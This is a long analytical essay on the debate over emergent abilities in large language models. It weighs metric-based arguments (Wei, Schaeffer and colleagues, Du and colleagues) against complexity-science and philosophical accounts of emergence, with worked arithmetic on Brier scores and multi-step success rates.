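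Two researchers interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) accepted part of the argument but raised objections. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic praised the way the paper breaks tasks into steps, but said that the literature also shows jumps in one-step predictions and under continuous metrics. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University objected that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will improve abruptly, or when, and said the abilities are still unpredictable in that sense. The formula supports her point for exact match, because using it to predict the model size at which scores will rise sharply requires already knowing how fast the loss on that particular task is falling.

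## The defence of all-or-nothing metrics

Wei accepts the arithmetic in the mirage argument but still thinks that the jumps matter. In his 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he grants that performance on some tasks jumps under exact match but improves smoothly under another metric. He replies that exact match is often the metric people care about.

Wei lists four reasons why emergent abilities are notable. First, smaller models' scores don't predict them. Second, developers don't specify them when training a model to predict the next word. Third, nobody knows how many exist, because nobody has tested every possible task. Fourth, further scaling should produce more. The mirage argument mainly threatens the first reason. Even if every ability arrived gradually, developers would still get abilities they hadn't asked for or tested.

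### What a user wants from a sum

Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23, where the only acceptable answer is 38. Perhaps 37 is closer to 38 than −2.591 is, but he thinks partial credit for 37 would not help much in judging whether the model can add, and that any rule for giving that credit would be arbitrary. Two reasonable rules can easily disagree. For example, 98 has fewer wrong digits than 40, but 40 is much closer to 38 in value. Wei adds that researchers work to improve whatever score a benchmark reports, so the score should measure the behaviour they want.

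On some tasks partial credit makes even less sense. When Wei and colleagues replotted written tasks under several metrics in 2022, they left out word unscrambling because they thought exact match was the only sensible metric for it. A model that returns the scrambled letters unchanged has every letter right and probably a few in the right place, so a metric that gave credit for each correct letter would reward copying the question.

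The charge of arbitrariness holds against token edit distance but not against every continuous metric. The probability a model gives to the correct answer, "38", involves no judgement about which wrong answers are nearly right. It is also the model's expected exact-match score if its answers are sampled from its own probabilities. When sampled, a model that gives 38 a probability of 0.01 will produce it ten times as often as one that gives it 0.001, but both score zero if they must give their most probable answer and that answer is wrong.

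The argument from what users need is also weaker for multiple choice. People need correct sums, but hardly anyone outside an examination needs a model to choose from a list of answers. Multiple choice grade is a proxy for knowledge that a user would want in some other form. This weakness affects much of Wei's list, since MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, alone supplied 51 of the 137 abilities.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) offers a better defence of accuracy on such tests, arguing that the metric should show whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones. The paper compares two models that ignore the question and always give the same probabilities. On a test with four options, each right equally often, a model that is always certain of A has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% scores half that,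 0.75, though it is no better at telling right options from wrong ones.

This is a problem for the experiment in which Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score and the jumps disappeared. The four tasks they show have two, two, four and five options per question, so an even spread of probability scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8. Improvement that stops at those values only means that the model has become less confident in its guesses. Wei and colleagues had reported a similar effect in LaMDA, where larger models gave less extreme probabilities, which is why the average loss on right and wrong options could fall together. Researchers should therefore compare a smooth Brier curve with the score for an even spread before treating it as evidence of a growing ability.

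### Surrogates, and tasks that stay sharp

Wei thinks a smoother surrogate metric would be very significant if it let researchers predict the metric people care about. To test this, they would take the loss and accuracy of several small models, extrapolate the loss to a large model, and convert the result into an exact-match score. In 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that this worked, and his team had not been able to do it with their own loss curves.

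He also denies that every task has a surrogate metric that improves smoothly. On arithmetic with altered rules, LaMDA's cross-entropy loss is only slightly smoother than its exact-match score. On transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, the loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. Each LaMDA model is about twice the size of the one before, so wide gaps between model sizes are unlikely to explain these abrupt changes.

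The kink matters because the mirage argument depends on the assumption that loss on the task falls smoothly, whereas the best-known scaling laws describe loss on text in general. The two can differ. Wei suggests in *Some intuitions about large language models* that when overall loss falls from 4 to 3, arithmetic may improve a great deal while grammar, already perfect, does not improve at all. Still, one kinked curve from one model family is weak evidence that loss on single tasks often falls unevenly.

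Wei also points to partial-credit metrics from BIG-bench, under which scores rise sharply at the same size as before. Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that BLEU and ROUGE are themselves sharp, which partly answers this point. But the 2022 plots also included BLEURT, in which a trained network rates how close a text is to the reference, and the simulations don't cover it. It isn't clear how much a BLEURT rating means when the answer is a number.

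Berti and colleagues also object to how Schaeffer and colleagues searched BIG-bench for jumps. According to their survey, the search counted a curve as emergent only if its emergence score exceeded 100, whereas Berti and colleagues would also have accepted scores between 20 and 100. The objection is fair, because a cutoff of 100 turns a continuous score into an all-or-nothing verdict, which is what Schaeffer and colleagues criticise in other metrics. But a nearly flat curve that gains five points at the end can score above 30, so a cutoff of 20 would let in some curves that nobody would call a breakthrough.

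Besides tasks on which scores fall before they rise, Wei cites chain-of-thought prompting, with which small models do worse than when they answer directly and large models do much better. In his view, small models can't sustain a long chain of reasoning, and the steps they write make their answers worse. Two smooth curves can cross, so the reversal needn't involve a jump. A user would still notice it, because the better way to prompt a model depends on its size.

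### Axes and missing sizes

Some critics blame the logarithmic axis on which researchers usually plot model size, rather than the metric, and argue that a linear axis would make the curve look smooth. Wei replotted GPT-3's arithmetic scores on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters, although the plot was harder to read. He argues that a logarithmic axis suits the way developers scale models, which is by multiplying their size rather than adding to it. The PaLM models, for example, went from 8 to 62 to 540 billion parameters. He answers the suggestion that he should have fitted some other curve by saying that the shape stays the same when error rates are plotted with both axes logarithmic.

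GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition show that the choice of axis changes where the curve is steepest. Accuracy was under 1% for the small models. If it was still about 1% at 6.7 billion parameters, it rose by roughly 1.1 points per extra billion up to 13 billion, and by only 0.4 per billion from there to 175 billion, so the steepest part comes early on a linear axis. Per doubling of size, the same two rises are about 7 points and 19 points, so the steepest part comes late on a logarithmic axis. Wei's argument depends only on the smallest models scoring near zero, which they do on either axis.

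A logarithmic vertical axis can also mislead, by making a sharp rise look gradual. Schaeffer and colleagues used one for the plot in which extra test questions reveal steady improvement in GPT-3's arithmetic. Berti and colleagues object that accuracy on this plot still goes from under 10% to nearly 100% at the largest size. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 10% to 100% takes up no more room than one from 0.1% to 1%. Such a scale is useful for finding a trend to extrapolate, but it doesn't show clearly when a model becomes useful.

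The objection that sizes are missing between the tested models is harder to dismiss. Nobody expects a model with 1,000,000 parameters to guess and one with 1,000,001 to be right 90% of the time, so with enough sizes in between, the improvement would surely look continuous. Wei calls this reasonable in theory, but answers that developers don't train such closely spaced models. Even if they did, he says, scores would stay flat up to some size and then begin to rise, and nobody could predict the rise from the flat scores. Following a suggestion by Tal Linzen, he allows that the definition of emergence could include a minimum size, because a model with one or two parameters lacks every ability.

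On this answer, an ability need not appear sharply to count as emergent, but it must be unpredictable from smaller models. Wei says developers could forecast GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with as little as a thousandth of its computation, while other behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half of GPT-4's computation. His argument also requires the smaller models' scores to be truly flat, but on some tasks larger tests and repeated attempts have detected tiny success rates that grow with model size. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% to 1% looks flat on an ordinary plot, but a logarithmic plot makes the trend visible long before scores are high.

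### The hurdle and the long task

Boaz Barak's example of an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher, while the share of hurdles he clears rises sharply, illustrates the mirage argument well. But Barak, writing on Windows on Theory, doesn't conclude that all emergent abilities are mirages. Suppose the athlete's jumps vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 cm. He clears a one-metre hurdle about 2% of the time when his average is 90 cm, and about 98% of the time when it is 110 cm. A coach can predict this rise because the jumps and the hurdle are measured on the same scale. For a language model, loss corresponds to jump height, but nobody has established what loss a model must reach to repair a large program.

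Barak thinks some jumps are more than mirages because many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, succeed only if every step does. He compares them to tossing several coins and needing heads on all of them. If a task has 100 steps and each is 97% reliable, the whole task succeeds about 5% of the time. That rises to 37% if each step is 99% reliable, and to about 90% at 99.9%. For someone who needs the whole task done, this small gain in per-step reliability turns an almost useless system into a usable one.

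He says that the success curve becomes much sharper as the number of coins grows. That is true when success is plotted against the reliability of one coin. With a single coin, success rises from 10% to 90% as reliability goes from 0.10 to 0.90; with 100 coins, it does so as reliability goes from about 0.977 to 0.999. But when success is plotted against model size on a logarithmic axis, and loss per step follows a power law, extra steps delay the rise without making it steeper, just as extra tokens do in a sum.

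Barak also makes a stronger point, which doesn't depend on steepness. People may not know how to split a complex task into simple, predictable parts until someone has solved it. The parts are obvious in four-digit addition, because everyone knows the method, but not in the proof of an unproved theorem, where a metric such as edit distance has nothing to compare the output with. So even if developers can forecast a model's loss exactly, they may not be able to predict which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the computation could not.

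Slides on the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, from a Stanford reading group in March 2026, contain a related objection. Many abilities that people care about may not be smooth functions of the probability of each token, and sudden transitions are common in mathematics. One example in the slides is cliques in random graphs. A clique is a group of points in which every pair is linked. If each pair in a large set of points is linked with some probability, then as that probability rises smoothly, the chance that the graph contains a clique of a given size goes from almost 0 to almost 1 over a narrow range, even though the clique is a property of the graph and not an artefact of measurement.

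### Smooth benchmarks and useful abilities

Matthew Barnett posted the abstract of Schaeffer and colleagues' paper on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, on 2 May 2023. He thought the result was important partly because people could forecast dangerous abilities if abilities are predictable. One commenter replied that a straight line on an abstract graph is little help to someone who doesn't know how the graph relates to real tasks. The commenter didn't know at what perplexity a model could rewrite a codebase unaided, develop a new pathogen or improve its own training. They also quoted a long passage, which they presented as the reaction of Gwern and Eliezer, two well-known writers on the forum. According to the passage, nothing about a loss of 0.80 bits per character on a standard test text explains why such a model is useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless.

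Another participant replied that if a benchmark measured hacking well, researchers could forecast performance on it once they had corrected for the metric. The sceptic said they had never seen this work, because either the benchmark wasn't smooth or it stopped tracking the real task at an unexpected time. When pressed for examples, the sceptic eventually named the ratings of Go programs, when chain-of-thought reasoning starts to work, arithmetic, and DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold, but from memory and without charts. The other participant suspected that nobody had built a good benchmark for hacking, and blamed a lack of effort. Neither participant produced a case that would settle the dispute.

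One critic observed that nobody had designed the BIG-bench tasks to show jumps, whereas the smoother metrics came afterwards, to explain the jumps away. A defender of the paper thought partial credit was natural enough, and predicted that progress on most benchmarks would stay gradual under edit distance and the Brier score. A critic then asked what these metrics had successfully predicted in the two and a half years since. The question is fair, because anyone who has already seen the whole of a rising curve can find a metric that makes it straight.

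One commenter made the more useful point that an AI able to design 90% of a pathogen might be harmless, while one able to design all of it might be deadly. The commenter took this as a reason to look for continuous metrics that correlate with such abilities. This position accepts both Wei's view of what matters and Schaeffer and colleagues' advice on what to measure, which are compatible.

A later comment attributed most emergent abilities to data contamination, the presence of test questions in the training text. It cited small models that did surprisingly well on a 2025 mathematics competition, where several problems had close matches online. Contamination could produce some jumps on fixed exams if only large models memorise the answers. It explains arithmetic poorly, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers and few can appear as worked sums on the web.

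### What each side would have to concede

The defence shows that a jump can matter in practice, but not that anything changed abruptly inside the model. In Barak's own research, he and his colleagues trained a network on parities, a task of telling whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string of bits is odd or even. Error and loss both dropped abruptly during training, while the weights on the relevant positions changed more gradually. If gradual changes in the weights can produce a sudden drop in loss, LaMDA's kink on transliteration doesn't prove that the model changed abruptly inside.

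Schaeffer and colleagues would have to concede that "mirage" is the wrong word for a threshold that users run into, and that a smooth curve drawn afterwards is not a forecast. They go some way towards this in their paper's limitations, where they remark that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences and that they knew of no study of whether human judgement itself has thresholds.

Wei would have to give up part of his definition. If small models already produce the right answer occasionally, and more often as size increases, the ability isn't absent from them, and "emergent" describes the size at which it becomes useful. He also presents chain-of-thought prompting as a sign of qualitative change in the model, and he would need evidence other than the score to support that. The two sides would still disagree about whether measurements on small models can predict the size at which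 an ability becomes useful.

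## The view that emergence concerns how a system works, not the shape of a curve

Wei and Schaeffer both look for emergence in plots of scores against model size. Some complexity scientists and philosophers think this is the wrong place to look. In the older scientific sense of the word, a property is emergent because of how a system's parts produce it, and it can appear gradually or suddenly.

In an explainer on language models, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes two senses of emergence. In the complex-systems sense, emergence means that the behavior of the whole is hard to predict from its parts, as with ant colonies and market prices. A car is a poor example, because engineers designed its parts and know how they fit together. By this standard, every ability of a neural network is emergent, since programmers specify only the network's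 basic structure and training algorithm and then have to find out what it has learned. In the newer sense, only abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow are emergent.

The US House Science Committee wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked the 2022 paper, but Schaeffer and colleagues' argument applies only to the newer sense of emergence. CSET also points out that the 2022 definition, read literally, covers gradual improvement too. For example, a professional basketball player has abilities he lacked at age five, and he acquired them gradually.

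### Anderson's molecules

Wei and colleagues took their general idea of emergence from *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), a physicist's paper on the limits of deduction. Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that someone who knew those laws could work out from them how large collections of particles behave. Physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity after they had every law they needed.

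In one of his examples, the change is gradual. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen passes through the base about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out each time. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had observed it flipping at a measurable rate, although in theory it must. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips for practical purposes, so chemists treat it as permanently left-handed or right-handed. As molecules get heavier, the flipping slows, and eventually a description that treats their shape as fixed works better.

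Anderson also says that a crystal "suddenly and unpredictably" displays a new symmetry, so the 2022 reading has some basis in his essay. But he adds that phase transitions are mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles, which real systems approach but never reach. If the comparison with language models holds, a perfectly sharp jump is an idealisation for them too, and real curves are only more or less steep.

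### Weak and strong emergence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergence in general as a combination of dependence and autonomy, in which the whole depends on its parts but is in some way independent of them. Philosophers disagree about how much independence emergence requires.

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it from truths about the lower level, even in principle. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case, because a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. If he is right, nature must have further basic laws that connect physical states with experiences.

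Anyone with a language model's weights and the prompt can calculate its output, so its test scores follow from lower-level facts and are not strongly emergent. CSET sets strong emergence aside for that reason. The philosopher Mark Bedau rejects it for science generally. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he calls it "uncomfortably like magic" and finds no thriving research programme that uses it.

His own definition is more modest. Suppose a system is made of small parts whose states change according to a rule. A state of the whole system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from that rule and the external conditions, but only by simulating the system. If the system is closed and the rule is deterministic, the only external condition is the system's starting state.

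Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. A pattern of five living cells called the R pentomino grows irregularly under this rule and throws off small moving patterns known as gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run the game. After 1,103 steps, the pattern settles into a stable state that fits in an area of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau stresses that even an ideal calculator would have to go through the steps, though it would do so faster, so the need to run the game has nothing to do with human limitations.

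Chalmers defines weak emergence more loosely, as a consequence of the lower level that is unexpected given that level's principles. In notes from 1990 appended to the paper, he calls emergence a psychological property that depends on what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce. This is close to the 2022 usage, in which researchers' surprise matters a lot, whereas Bedau's definition depends only on which derivations exist.

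This view also separates emergence from unpredictability. An observer can run the Game of Life from many random starting positions, measure how often a glider soon appears, and state the result as a statistical law. The frequency is then predictable, even though the appearance of a glider from a given start is weakly emergent. Similarly, nobody can derive a model's pre-training loss from its design without training it, but researchers can forecast the loss well using scaling laws. Laboratories may therefore be able to predict an ability from smaller models even if it is weakly emergent.

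### Coarse-graining and screening off

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) apply the complex-systems sense of emergence to language models in detail. All three work at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. They complain that the literature on language models has almost entirely lost Anderson's basic point, and that most of the roughly 100 papers in Berti and colleagues' survey equate emergence with abilities appearing discontinuously.

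They require at least a coarse-graining, a description of a system that replaces its many details with a few summary variables. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and describing it fully with the laws of motion takes six numbers for each molecule, three for position and three for momentum. Fluid dynamics describes the same air with bulk quantities such as mass and pressure.

A coarse-graining is only useful if its variables are enough to predict what happens next. Krakauer and colleagues say that such variables "screen off" the details. In terms of probability, this means

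P(future | summary variables, details) = P(future | summary variables)

where "future" refers to the later values of the summary variables. Someone who already knows the pressure and flow of the air predicts its later flow no better by also learning where each molecule is. In practice the equality often holds only roughly. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of unemployment and interest rates, which help economists to predict recessions without tracking every individual, though imperfectly.

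On this account, a jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A new description can become useful without an abrupt change, and a computer program that lacks its last control loop fails completely until a programmer adds it, though nobody would call that improvement emergent.

The comparison with a program matters because language models are partly engineered. Krakauer and colleagues use "knowledge-out" emergence to describe systems such as a quartz crystal, whose simple, identical parts interact to produce an electrical response to pressure that nobody designed or selected. They contrast these with "knowledge-in" systems such as brains, economies and language models, which take in large amounts of structure from their surroundings. Training adjusts every parameter of a language model individually, and a new ability may simply reflect what was in the data. Good behaviour on a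 test therefore can't establish emergence, and researchers have to look at how the network produces that behaviour.

Besides the minimum requirement, Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, at least some of which typically hold when the word applies. The table uses examples they discuss.

| Condition | What it requires | Possible example in a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More parts of the same kind produce a new internal organisation with a simpler description | A new statistical pattern in the weights of an image network |
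| Criticality | A rapid change, like a phase transition, brings a new organisation | A sudden fall in loss as a model acquires syntax |
| Compression | The system uses a compressed internal model of its data | A representation of the board in a network trained on Othello moves |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" for encoding regularities | Units for abstract features in a transformer |
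| Generalisation | Abilities learned on one task solve different tasks | Language models that forecast changing numerical systems without further training |

### How good is the evidence?

Krakauer and colleagues reject some evidence of emergence because it consists only of a curve. In double descent, a network's loss on test data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. Researchers had proposed this as a sign of emergence, but ordinary linear and polynomial regression can produce the same shape. More convincing to them is unpublished work by Guth and Ménard, who found that the statistics of a network's weights change in kind at the peak of the curve. Krakauer and colleagues accept this as an emergent capability because the improvement in performance came with a new structure inside the network. However, the network was convolutional, a type used mostly for images.

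The best-known case among transformers is OthelloGPT. Researchers trained it only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. This looks like a coarse-graining, since a player can tell which moves are legal from the state of the board, without knowing how the pieces got there. It involved no increase in scale and no jump in performance. But Krakauer and colleagues remain unsure about this case. A later analysis described the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", which would make it much less compact than it seemed, and they think there is only weak evidence that the network uses the representation to choose its moves.

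They sort the claims about language models into three kinds: sharp improvements with scale, abilities that nobody trained for, and internal models of the world. They find the evidence for all three suggestive but incomplete, and think the third kind has the strongest support. The first two kinds depend on the assumptions that the abilities are general, that simpler models lack them, and that the training data doesn't explain them. Outsiders can rarely check the last assumption because most training data is secret.

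They also doubt the comparison between benchmark jumps and phase transitions. Temperature is a single quantity that an experimenter can raise, whereas "scale" summarizes billions of parameters and a vast body of text in one number, so two models of similar scale can differ in many ways.

### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A capability is emergent when skill at a task rests on a new internal organisation. Emergent intelligence is the use of coarse-grained ideas to solve a broad range of problems efficiently, often by analogy. For example, physicists use the inverse square law, with small changes, for gravity, electrostatics and sound. A calculator has many efficient procedures but no way to turn one into another. Krakauer and colleagues think language models have shown emergent capability at best, and compare them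 to a large collection of calculators.

In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026), a philosopher at the Australian National University, replies that this standard would exclude most human thought. Kilov cites a 1980 experiment by Gick and Holyoak in which people first read a story about a general who splits his army to take a fortress. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is again to divide the force, by aiming several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. When the story was presented as part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 people solved the problem.

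Expertise doesn't transfer well either. Chess experts remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed randomly. Expert bridge players adapt worse than novices to arbitrary changes in the rules. Kilov concludes that human experts are more like the collection of calculators than the physicist with one law, and that millions of specialised modules could therefore amount to general intelligence.

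He gives good evidence against the idea that people spontaneously reason by analogy. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they can, because when Gick and Holyoak told people to use the story as a hint, everyone in one experiment solved the problem and 76% in another gave a complete or partial solution. Krakauer and colleagues put great weight on this effect of a few words of instruction, and say that nobody has yet shown it in a language model. Kilov accepts that the inverse square law is a real example of what they describe. His reply is about what should count as intelligence, and does not affect their argument about jumps.

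### Do the examples in the prompt do the work?

Language models respond to instructions and examples, at least in their behaviour. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues think in-context learning, the ability to learn from the solved examples in a few-shot prompt, explains the abilities others had called emergent.

A few-shot score, such as GPT-3's on arithmetic, reflects the model's skill at using the examples in the prompt as well as its skill at the task. Lu and colleagues attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to in-context learning combined with the model's memory and knowledge of language. Instruction-tuned models are harder to explain this way because they can often do tasks without examples. Lu and colleagues argue that instruction tuning probably leads these models to use in-context learning implicitly.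 If so, one general ability improves with scale, rather than the 137 abilities Wei listed.

This explanation would make the list less alarming, and Krakauer and colleagues write that, in this argument, in-context learning grows predictably. But two solved sums contain far too little information to teach a model addition, even if they can show it what kind of answer to give, so much of the skill must already be in the weights. The explanation also leaves open why the same examples help a large model and not a small one. If only large models can learn in context, that ability is itself emergent in the 2022 sense.

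*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) makes a different objection. Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, asks what Lu and colleagues would accept as truly emergent. They seem to want an ability that comes from the model alone, without help from the prompt. But a network does nothing without an input, and at the level of its neurons nothing distinguishes an example from an instruction or a question. He concludes that whatever the network does with a prompt is the work of the network as a whole. This is a fair point about the word "emergent", but a researcher can still give the same model the same questions with and without examples, and compare the scores to see how much the examples contribute.

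### Havlík's defence of the word

Havlík thinks that language models' abilities are emergent for a reason that the arguments about metrics don't address. An artificial neuron just adds up weighted signals and passes on a result. Yet even with a description of all the neurons, nobody can work out what the network will be able to do. He suggests that Bedau's definition may apply here, with training in the role of simulation, since developers can discover a network's abilities only by training it.

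He also points to how sensitive training is. In a 2021 study by Summers and Dinneen, changing one starting weight by about one part in ten billion could affect the result as much as choosing all new starting weights. He compares this to the weather, which follows deterministic laws but magnifies tiny differences.

He uses a thought experiment to reject definitions based on scale. If developers had only ever built large models, they could not have compared them with small ones, so no ability would have counted as emergent under the 2022 definition, even though the abilities and their causes would have been the same. This is a good argument that the definition describes a comparison between models and explains little about how any one of them works.

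Havlík's own criterion has the opposite fault, because it applies to everything a network learns. By that criterion, naming chemical elements, which improved smoothly with size, is as emergent as three-digit addition. The sensitivity of training doesn't distinguish them either.

Havlík's view also conflicts with that of Krakauer and colleagues, although both appeal to complexity science. He thinks a network shows emergence because there is no short account of how its neurons produce its abilities. Krakauer and colleagues require a short description at the higher level. A system can meet both conditions, as Anderson's crystals do, but it can also meet only one. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic who found that they could describe a model's mechanisms faithfully only with an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". That complexity fits Havlík's idea of emergence but is evidence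 against emergence as Krakauer and colleagues define it. The two sides could agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether its abilities are emergent.

### A different question from the one asked in 2022

Suppose two model families both go from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition between the same two sizes. The larger model in one family has learned a general procedure for carrying digits, while its counterpart in the other has accumulated thousands of special rules that cover most sums. The scores are identical under every metric, but Krakauer and colleagues would call only the first model's ability emergent. They would still call it emergent if the procedure had developed slowly and the scores had risen in a straight line.

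So the view replaces the 2022 question of whether tests on small models can predict when a large one will succeed. Knowing what counts as "emergent" doesn't answer that question. Krakauer and colleagues admit that they have no theory of which tasks a model will master by getting larger and which need a change in its internal structure. For safety, the distinction may matter little at first, because a model that can write a working cyberattack is dangerous whether it uses an elegant abstraction or a collection of heuristics. It would matter later, when the model meets a situation that its heuristics don't cover.

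The view is still useful to both sides. Krakauer and colleagues specify what Wei would need to find to show that a qualitative change lies behind chain-of-thought prompting: a new structure inside the larger models that explains why the technique works. They also give a reason why forecasts might fail. If a network reorganises at some size, its performance may follow a different scaling exponent from there on, and a line fitted to smaller models will miss the change. Forecasters could then look inside the models to learn when to distrust the line.

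### Measuring emergence inside a network

To apply the criteria to a trained model, a researcher would need to find a small set of summary variables in its activations (the numbers its neurons pass on) and show that they predict its behaviour about as well as the full set of activations does. The researcher would then need to alter those variables and check that the behaviour changes as expected. This is hard even for a board game with simple rules, as OthelloGPT shows. Researchers at least know what a carrying procedure for addition looks like, but nobody has a list of variables to look for in legal reasoning or persuasion.

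The criteria also lack thresholds. Krakauer and colleagues don't specify how few variables a description must have, or how much accuracy it can lose and still screen off the details. The fifth condition, generalisation, requires a score on new tasks, so researchers must again choose between all-or-nothing and continuous metrics.

*Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, describes two ways to measure it using information theory. One, by Erik Hoel and colleagues, applies to systems modelled as Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the present one. It compares the large-scale description of a system with the small-scale one, but researchers must first choose how to group the small-scale parts into larger ones. Two researchers who grouped the same neurons differently could therefore get different values for the same network, much as two metrics give different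 curves for the same outputs.

Fernando Rosas and colleagues' measure avoids that choice. It separates the information that parts of a system carry individually from the information they carry only in combination. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) applies a measure of this kind to the activations of agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The measure adds up the information the whole network carries about the future of its single components and about its own future as a whole, using formulas for variables with a bell-shaped distribution. The paper reports that this sum predicts the agents' final reward. Researchers can therefore compute such a number for a trained network, but it doesn't identify the summary variables or connect them to a particular ability. A high value for a language model would not show whether the model had learned to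 carry digits.

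## Whether thresholds survive continuous metrics

If the metric creates the jump, a continuous metric should remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that it did for GPT-3's arithmetic and for some of LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks. But a year later, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues described tasks on which models stay at chance for much of their training and then start to improve, under continuous metrics as well as all-or-nothing ones.

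Du and colleagues also plotted scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. Size alone is a poor guide to how much a model has learned, since a small model can make up for its size by training on more and better text. For example, LLaMA with 13 billion parameters beats the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU and took less computation to train. Pre-training loss reflects both the size of the model and the amount of text.

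### Thirty-one models and one corpus

The researchers trained every model on the same mixture of text, four parts English to one part Chinese, with the same 65,000-token vocabulary and a design close to LLaMA's. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a copy of each, called a checkpoint, and tested it. They also trained 28 other models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each.

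The twelve test datasets, six in English and six in Chinese, covered trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, school and professional exams, and mathematical word problems. On all twelve, models with the same loss got about the same score, whatever their size. When Du and colleagues plotted the scores against computation instead, the three large models followed separate curves on most tasks.

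On eight datasets, scores improved from the first checkpoints onwards. On the other four, all three large models stayed at chance until their loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed. Those four were two sets of exam questions, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, and two sets of word problems, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of it. Chance is 25% on the exams and practically zero on the word problems, where the model has to write the answer itself.

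MMLU has enough questions to reveal small improvements over guessing, so the size of the test can't explain the flat stretch. With 14,042 questions, the score of a model that guesses typically varies by only about 0.4 percentage points around 25%, so a true accuracy of 27% would stand out. On C-Eval, which has 1,346 questions, the variation is about 1.2 points.

The question format doesn't explain it either, because RACE, one of the eight datasets with steady improvement, also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt. Du and colleagues suspect that the cause is difficulty. A RACE question comes with an article to answer it from, while MMLU requires the model to already know the relevant law or chemistry.

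There is less evidence for the rise than the number of models suggests. All 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on the four tasks, so the rise appears only in the three long training runs, one for each model size. Du and colleagues checked their other finding, that models with equal loss get equal scores, on two outside model families, LLaMA and Pythia. They could not confirm the threshold with either, because the largest Pythia model never beats chance on MMLU or GSM8K and LLaMA's developers hadn't released the checkpoints. They did find similar bends when they ran their own three models on three BIG-bench tasks from the 2022 paper.

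### What a guess scores

For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with two continuous metrics, the Brier score and the average probability that the model gives to the correct option. Both improved once the loss fell below the threshold, just as accuracy did.

The Brier score had also been improving before the threshold, but this may not reflect the hidden progress that the mirage argument predicts, because the score can improve when a model just becomes less confident in its guesses. On a single four-option question, where a lower score is better, full confidence in a wrong option scores 2 (1 for that option and 1 for the correct one), while an even spread scores 0.75.

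The same thing happens over a whole test. Suppose a model ignores the questions, always gives probability q to the same favourite option, and splits the rest evenly among the other three. If each option is correct equally often, then

average Brier score = 0.5 + q² + (1 − q)²/3

| Probability of the favourite option (q) | Expected accuracy | Average probability of the correct option | Average Brier score |
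|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 25% | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.70 | 25% | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 0.40 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The Brier score halves but the average probability of the correct option doesn't change, so that probability is the better metric for this purpose. Du and colleagues don't count the earlier improvement as progress on the task, because the Brier score in the experiment was no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

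The rescoring of LaMDA has this weakness, and Du and colleagues think its published values show only the largest model doing better than guessing. They suspect that the values were divided by the number of options, because the smallest model's score of 0.25 on a task about Swahili and English proverbs would otherwise be too high. The arithmetic supports them, since with five options or fewer, an undivided score of 0.25 would require an average probability of at least 0.55 on the correct option, which is implausible for a model that picks answers at about chance level. After division, an even spread of probability scores 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16 on the four tasks, and only the largest LaMDA model beats those values. If they are right, scores still rise above chance only at the largest size, as they did under multiple choice grade.

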